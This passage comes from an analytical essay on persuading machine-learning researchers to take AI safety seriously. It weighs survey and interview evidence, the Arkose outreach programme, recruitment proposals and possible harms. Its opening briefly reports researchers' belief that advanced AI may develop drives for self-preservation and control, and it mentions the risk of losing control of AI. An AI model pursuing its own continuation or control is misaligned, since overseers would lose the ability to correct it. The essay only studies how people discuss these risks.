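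Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the sample included safety researchers who were both well read and worried. Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. Many therefore accepted the idea without knowing its name, and a speaker can probably describe it without using the term.

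Researchers' reactions also depended on which claim about the risk they were asked to judge. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. They might think the risk deserves some attention but still reject a forecast of doom.

### Existential risk as one concern among many

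Hobbhahn doesn't open with existential risk, but it remains one of his reasons for having the conversation. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to viewing AI safety mainly in terms of existential risk. They argue that this may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field covers, and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. They still consider existential risk important to research.

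Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how broad the field of AI safety is. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that are corrupted or unlike the rest, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They consider the broad sense of "AI safety" accurate, whereas Hobbhahn treated that reading of the term as a misunderstanding.

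Someone who works on robustness could plausibly lose interest if a visitor told them their work wasn't really AI safety. But the review can't show how often that happens, because it covers what people published, not why others stayed away. The variety it found also depends partly on the search terms, which included every form of the word "robust". The search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

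Some informal evidence suggests that different people respond to different concerns. An academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members told Hobbhahn that left-leaning colleagues responded more to algorithmic bias and unemployment, while conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to existential risk. Most of these colleagues were behavioural and biological scientists, so the pattern may not hold among machine-learning researchers.

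### The case for stating the danger plainly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, takes the opposite side in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. He also thinks watered-down messages look suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He says people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. A friend who helped draft the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial, and Soares admits the bill's failure fits both views.

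Soares's better evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national-security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But Soares reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment, so his evidence for bluntness comes mainly from other audiences. Their silence doesn't show that bluntness fails with them, because they may have had many reasons for not endorsing a book in public.

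Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the field's most cited researchers don't. This technique seems a poor fit for ML researchers, because an ML professor may well have an answer where a politician may not. The question also comes close to brushing people off, which Hobbhahn warns against. A sympathetic reader made the related point that it is usually a mistake to present a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so.

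Soares and Hobbhahn disagree less about tone. Soares says that he uses "cowardice" to describe the content of a message, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. Someone could calmly say at the outset that AI might cause human extinction, explain how, and then take objections seriously. Hobbhahn doesn't report trying exactly this. The closest example is probably the excerpt from Russell, a respected AI researcher, in Field's experiment. It summarizes the danger directly, and respondents found it the most plausible of the four passages.

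Prominent people in the field now speak more openly about losing control of AI than they did in 2022. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement is about control and doesn't mention extinction, much as Hobbhahn would advise, but many leading researchers had signed a 2023 statement that named extinction. Because experts have signed both kinds of statement, the signatures don't show which is the better opening. But they make it easier to mention existential risk without sounding like an outsider. Hobbhahn's advice to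 leave it out may therefore be more outdated than his advice to explain the mechanism.

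## What the conversations changed and whether outreach is worth its costs

### What Gates's interviewees reported later

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 participants to ask, yes or no, whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

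The question about beliefs did not cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction. About 60% of the researchers who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. Gates's collaborators think this shows that unconvinced researchers still found the discussion interesting, but some may have come away with firmer reasons for doubt. The effects were also self-reported, to someone who had paid the researchers. Without a comparison group, Gates couldn't separate the interview's effect from that of the AI advances that spring.

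Of the 12 people who took a new action, seven had said during the interview that they weren't interested in alignment research, and five had no recorded answer. Eleven people who had expressed interest answered the follow-up, and none of them reported a new action. This may be coincidence. If each of the 11 had been as likely to act as everyone else (15%), there would still be about an 18% chance that none of them did. The follow-up email had no question about what the actions were, so they could range from reading a paper to starting a project.

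The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49 across 50 people). Of the 19 who had said no, seven still reported a lasting effect later, but none reported a new action. Asking this question at the end of such a conversation can therefore help predict whether it will have a lasting effect. The correlation is weaker evidence of persuasion, because an agreeable person might say yes to Gates both times. When a researcher expected AGI, and whether they accepted the risk arguments, did not help Gates predict the effects.

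### Who might work on alignment

Of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested in alignment research. Gates often skipped the question with sceptics, so the share among all 97 was probably lower. If nobody without a recorded answer was interested, it would be 13%.

Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested mostly felt the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other priorities and skills. Some wanted examples from current systems, and such examples are easier to find now than in 2022.

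Gates suspects that many people took the question to be whether they had room for a project related to their existing research. This would help explain why accepting the alignment argument made so little difference to people's interest in working on it. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Gates chose which sceptics to ask, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Still, it suggests that offering researchers a list of suitable projects might recruit more of them than a better argument would.

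Hobbhahn knows of people who got into AI safety because of conversations with him, but he doesn't say how many. In a later note he guessed that fewer than one in ten people meaningfully change what they do. By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so this is not an estimate for academics.

### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered much of what the interviewees had said they would need. Its staff held one-to-one calls with mid-career ML professionals to explain the risks, suggest research related to each person's field, and point out jobs and funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Arkose $683,000 in mid-2023. Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the people had only one. Gates held most of the early calls before Victoria Brook took over as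 executive director.

Arkose emailed invitations to 200 to 500 ML professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. In an earlier funding bid, Arkose reported that the rate had dropped from 2.9% to 1.7% after Brook took over. It suggested that this was because it had already contacted the most promising people and because Brook's time zone was inconvenient for researchers in the United States. In its last appeal for funds, Arkose judged that 46% of the people who came through direct outreach had no prior knowledge of AI safety and that another 25% were largely unfamiliar with it.

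In Arkose's headline result, 78% of professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of the 311 callers gave feedback, so the 78% represents about 126 of roughly 162 people. The share of all callers who benefited could be anywhere from 41%, if the calls helped none of those who didn't respond, to 88%, if they helped all of them. The true share is probably closer to 41%, because people who found a call useful have more reason to give feedback.

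It is also unclear what "accelerated" means here. Of the 115 people who had given feedback by the time of the earlier bid, 42 chose an acceleration of one to three months, the most common answer. Respondents answered right after the call, so they were predicting what they would do. Someone who had never heard of AI safety had no planned date for getting involved, so it is hard to say what the call brought forward.

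Arkose also sent people a form six months after the call. This was a better test because Arkose asked what they had done. Of the 12 people who had replied by the time of the earlier bid, five had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Twelve replies are too few to estimate a rate, and people who had acted may have been more likely to answer. Arkose declined to publish individual successes, citing data privacy. It acknowledged that some people found their calls "actively unhelpful", though it thought such cases were rare.

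Arkose expected a year of about 300 calls to cost roughly $1,000 per call. Dividing the 2023 grant by all 311 calls gives about $2,200 per call, although the grant also paid for starting the organisation and a website listing papers and jobs. Either cost would be low if the calls led to months of extra safety research, but the published results don't show that they did.

In May 2025 Arkose (2025) warned publicly that it needed at least another $200,000 and might close, and it closed soon afterwards. It had applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work. Several said it fell just short of their standard for funding, and it received little or no feedback. When a reader asked why funders had turned it down, Arkose mentioned the risk that poor outreach could make senior people less interested in AI safety, but called this "just a guess".

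The closure is therefore not evidence that funders thought the calls did harm. Arkose's earlier bid had listed three other ways the project could fail, any of which could have deterred funders: there might be too few people to contact, one call might not be enough to make someone change direction in mid-career, or AI safety might not be short of researchers. Gates has since turned to the public, announcing Humans in Control, a group that organises people across party lines to support AI safeguards.

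### How much recruitment could achieve

Peter Park, a behavioural scientist, proposed the most ambitious version of outreach in 2022. He wanted to recruit all capabilities researchers to work on AI safety until someone solved the alignment problem. Volunteers would hold one-to-one conversations and train newcomers to recruit and mentor others. Park compared capabilities research to burning fossil fuels and safety research to green energy. He hoped to make safety work prestigious enough to compete with the high salaries at AI companies.

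One critic replied that the plan was not viable. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and there were hundreds of thousands to convince if engineers were included. Talking to all of them would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours from people who could be doing safety research. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. The safety field also had too few mentors to absorb many recruits, as Park himself acknowledged.

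The critic also questioned whether recruiting capabilities researchers would slow AI progress much. Suppose that each doubling of research effort produces the same amount of progress in safety as in capabilities. If 100 of an illustrative 30,000 capabilities researchers joined 300 safety researchers, roughly the number in 2022, safety effort would grow by a third, or about 0.42 doublings, while capabilities effort would shrink by a third of one per cent, or about 0.005 doublings. Nearly all the benefit would come from the extra safety work, so it makes sense to recruit whoever would do that work best, which might be students.

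A supporter of Park's plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people drive progress towards general AI. If 100 of 1,000 people left, capabilities effort would fall by about 0.15 doublings, which is no longer negligible. The critic accepted that a smaller target made the plan more feasible but still doubted that better arguments would overcome the incentives to stay. These people are also the hardest to recruit, and their employers might replace them. Park's plan therefore looks unrealistic, but its failure would not be evidence against a smaller programme that finds a few good researchers.

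The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) tries to estimate the value of such smaller programmes. Field-building means increasing the number and skill of people doing AI safety research. The paper measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on making AI systems robust to deliberately misleading inputs. Its model gives extra weight to more senior people and more relevant topics, and counts research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed. It compares three programmes with paying someone directly to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

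| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event ranks highest in the model because it cost only about $15 per person and attracted many professors, each counted as ten scientists. But this result depends on assuming that people who stayed for more than five minutes did slightly more relevant research afterwards. A reader who examined the code found that this assumption adds up to about half a research year per attendee, and was surprised that a social event could achieve so much.

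The Center for AI Safety used practitioners' beliefs to estimate how people's research would shift, and admits that this method is not robust. Different plausible views about which research is relevant could change the results more than a thousandfold. The model also assumes that people's research either stays the same or moves towards safety, so it can't show whether outreach does harm. It is mainly useful for identifying the need to measure whether people's research changes after such events.

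### Benefits that don't depend on recruitment

Hobbhahn thinks even academics who will never work on alignment should understand why other people consider it important, because they teach the next generation of researchers, review papers and set research agendas. Helping them understand this seems a more realistic aim for a single conversation than persuading them to change careers. Nobody has measured whether academics review or teach differently after these conversations.

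People doing outreach can also learn from these conversations. Hobbhahn found that academics had already done useful work on robustness, interpretability and control, and that safety researchers were sometimes reinventing it. He got advice on which code to use and whether a method works in practice. He also noticed from people's questions where he had skipped steps in his argument. These benefits are modest, but Hobbhahn could observe them directly, and he gained them even when the other person remained unconvinced.

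A reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* worried that the AI safety community was insular. In this reader's experience, safety researchers often assumed that mainstream researchers hadn't thought much about AGI, although many of them knew the arguments and held nuanced views. Gates partly disagreed, because most people in the larger set of interviews had not heard of alignment, but learned a lot from the conversations about gaps in their own understanding. Listening is worthwhile because a speaker can't tell beforehand whether someone has a considered objection or is hearing the argument for the first time.

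### How outreach could do harm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, warned that accusing capabilities researchers of hastening the apocalypse would make them dismiss later and better arguments. He was responding to a forum post that compared top AGI researchers to scientists in Iran's nuclear programme and proposed persuading them to stop. Byrnes recommended teaching the subject well and arguing gently and in good faith. He objects to hostile outreach, so his warning hardly applies to Gates's interviews. The high reply rate months later suggests that few of those interviewees felt mistreated, but it doesn't include people who ignored the original invitation.

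Even a polite speaker may meet resistance when telling people that their jobs do harm. Oliver Habryka, who took part in a 2022 debate about companies building AGI, thought better arguments would struggle to overcome this resistance because people have a financial interest in not understanding them. Another participant replied that pay was only a small part of the problem, since many ML researchers have other good job options and could discuss AGI much more without coming close to resigning. He thought fear of sounding strange did more to keep them quiet. Both explanations are plausible, but Habryka's applies mainly when a speaker wants people to leave their jobs, and Gates and Hobbhahn mostly asked for less.

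If outreach did persuade people to leave, the most safety-conscious would probably be the ones to go. A commenter on the post Byrnes was answering raised this problem. The post's author replied that a researcher's concern matters little if their work still speeds up AGI, and that people who became worried but stayed could push their companies towards safety. The second point is a good reason to talk to capabilities researchers without asking them to resign.

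Another commenter on the post feared that a mass campaign would make honest persuasion harder, because top researchers who heard the same message from many people might reasonably conclude that those people were taking part in an ideological struggle and had no considered views of their own. The commenter still thought this kind of strategy was worth pursuing if its supporters paid attention to the downsides. Individual conversations reduce the problem when the speaker responds to what the other person thinks. Arkose varied its pitch a great deal from call to call, but its invitation emails were only coarsely personalised, and most recipients got no outreach beyond the email.

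Outreach can also appear to succeed without changing anyone's research. Hobbhahn noticed that people sometimes wanted credit for working on safety and began to rationalise how their existing projects related to it. He admits doing this himself and recommends pointing it out kindly. His own advice to connect alignment to people's current work encourages the habit. It also makes the survey results harder to interpret, since a "new action" or an "accelerated involvement" could be an existing project relabelled as safety work. Some existing work is relevant to safety, though, so the useful check is whether the person has changed what they are trying to find out.

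Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that recruiting talented outsiders would help much, even if they did change direction. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he argued that you can't pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He wrote that they are used to problems where it is quickly obvious whether an answer is good, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He conceded that very talented people who were genuinely interested and had done the reading had a better chance than a random person, especially if they were still in their twenties. A version that MIRI updated in May 2025 omits the passage about geniuses but keeps his prediction that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise".

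How much weight this deserves depends on what kind of research is needed. Yudkowsky expects the decisive problems to appear suddenly and allow no second attempt, so he thinks experience with current systems helps little. A reader of the essay replied that many alignment researchers expect many early warnings and smaller failures first. If they are right, much of the work is improving oversight of existing systems, and experienced ML researchers are well suited to it. Yudkowsky's criticism also applies to most people already in AI safety, so it is not a reason to prefer them to newcomers.

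Warning people that AI could become extremely powerful may also encourage some of them to build it. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start the company. Yudkowsky also helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder. These examples are serious because both companies went on to lead development of the technology he warned about. But they don't show that the companies wouldn't have existed without him, and he influenced them through his writing and contacts rather than through conversations like Gates's.

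The post about stopping AGI researchers argued that people at DeepMind and OpenAI already know AGI might be powerful, so warning them reveals nothing new. A commenter disagreed, saying that explaining why AGI is dangerous also reveals something about how to achieve that power, which could influence what researchers try next. The risk was probably greater when few people took AGI seriously. Now that leading companies openly pursue it, one more conversation is unlikely to give an ML researcher the idea of building it.
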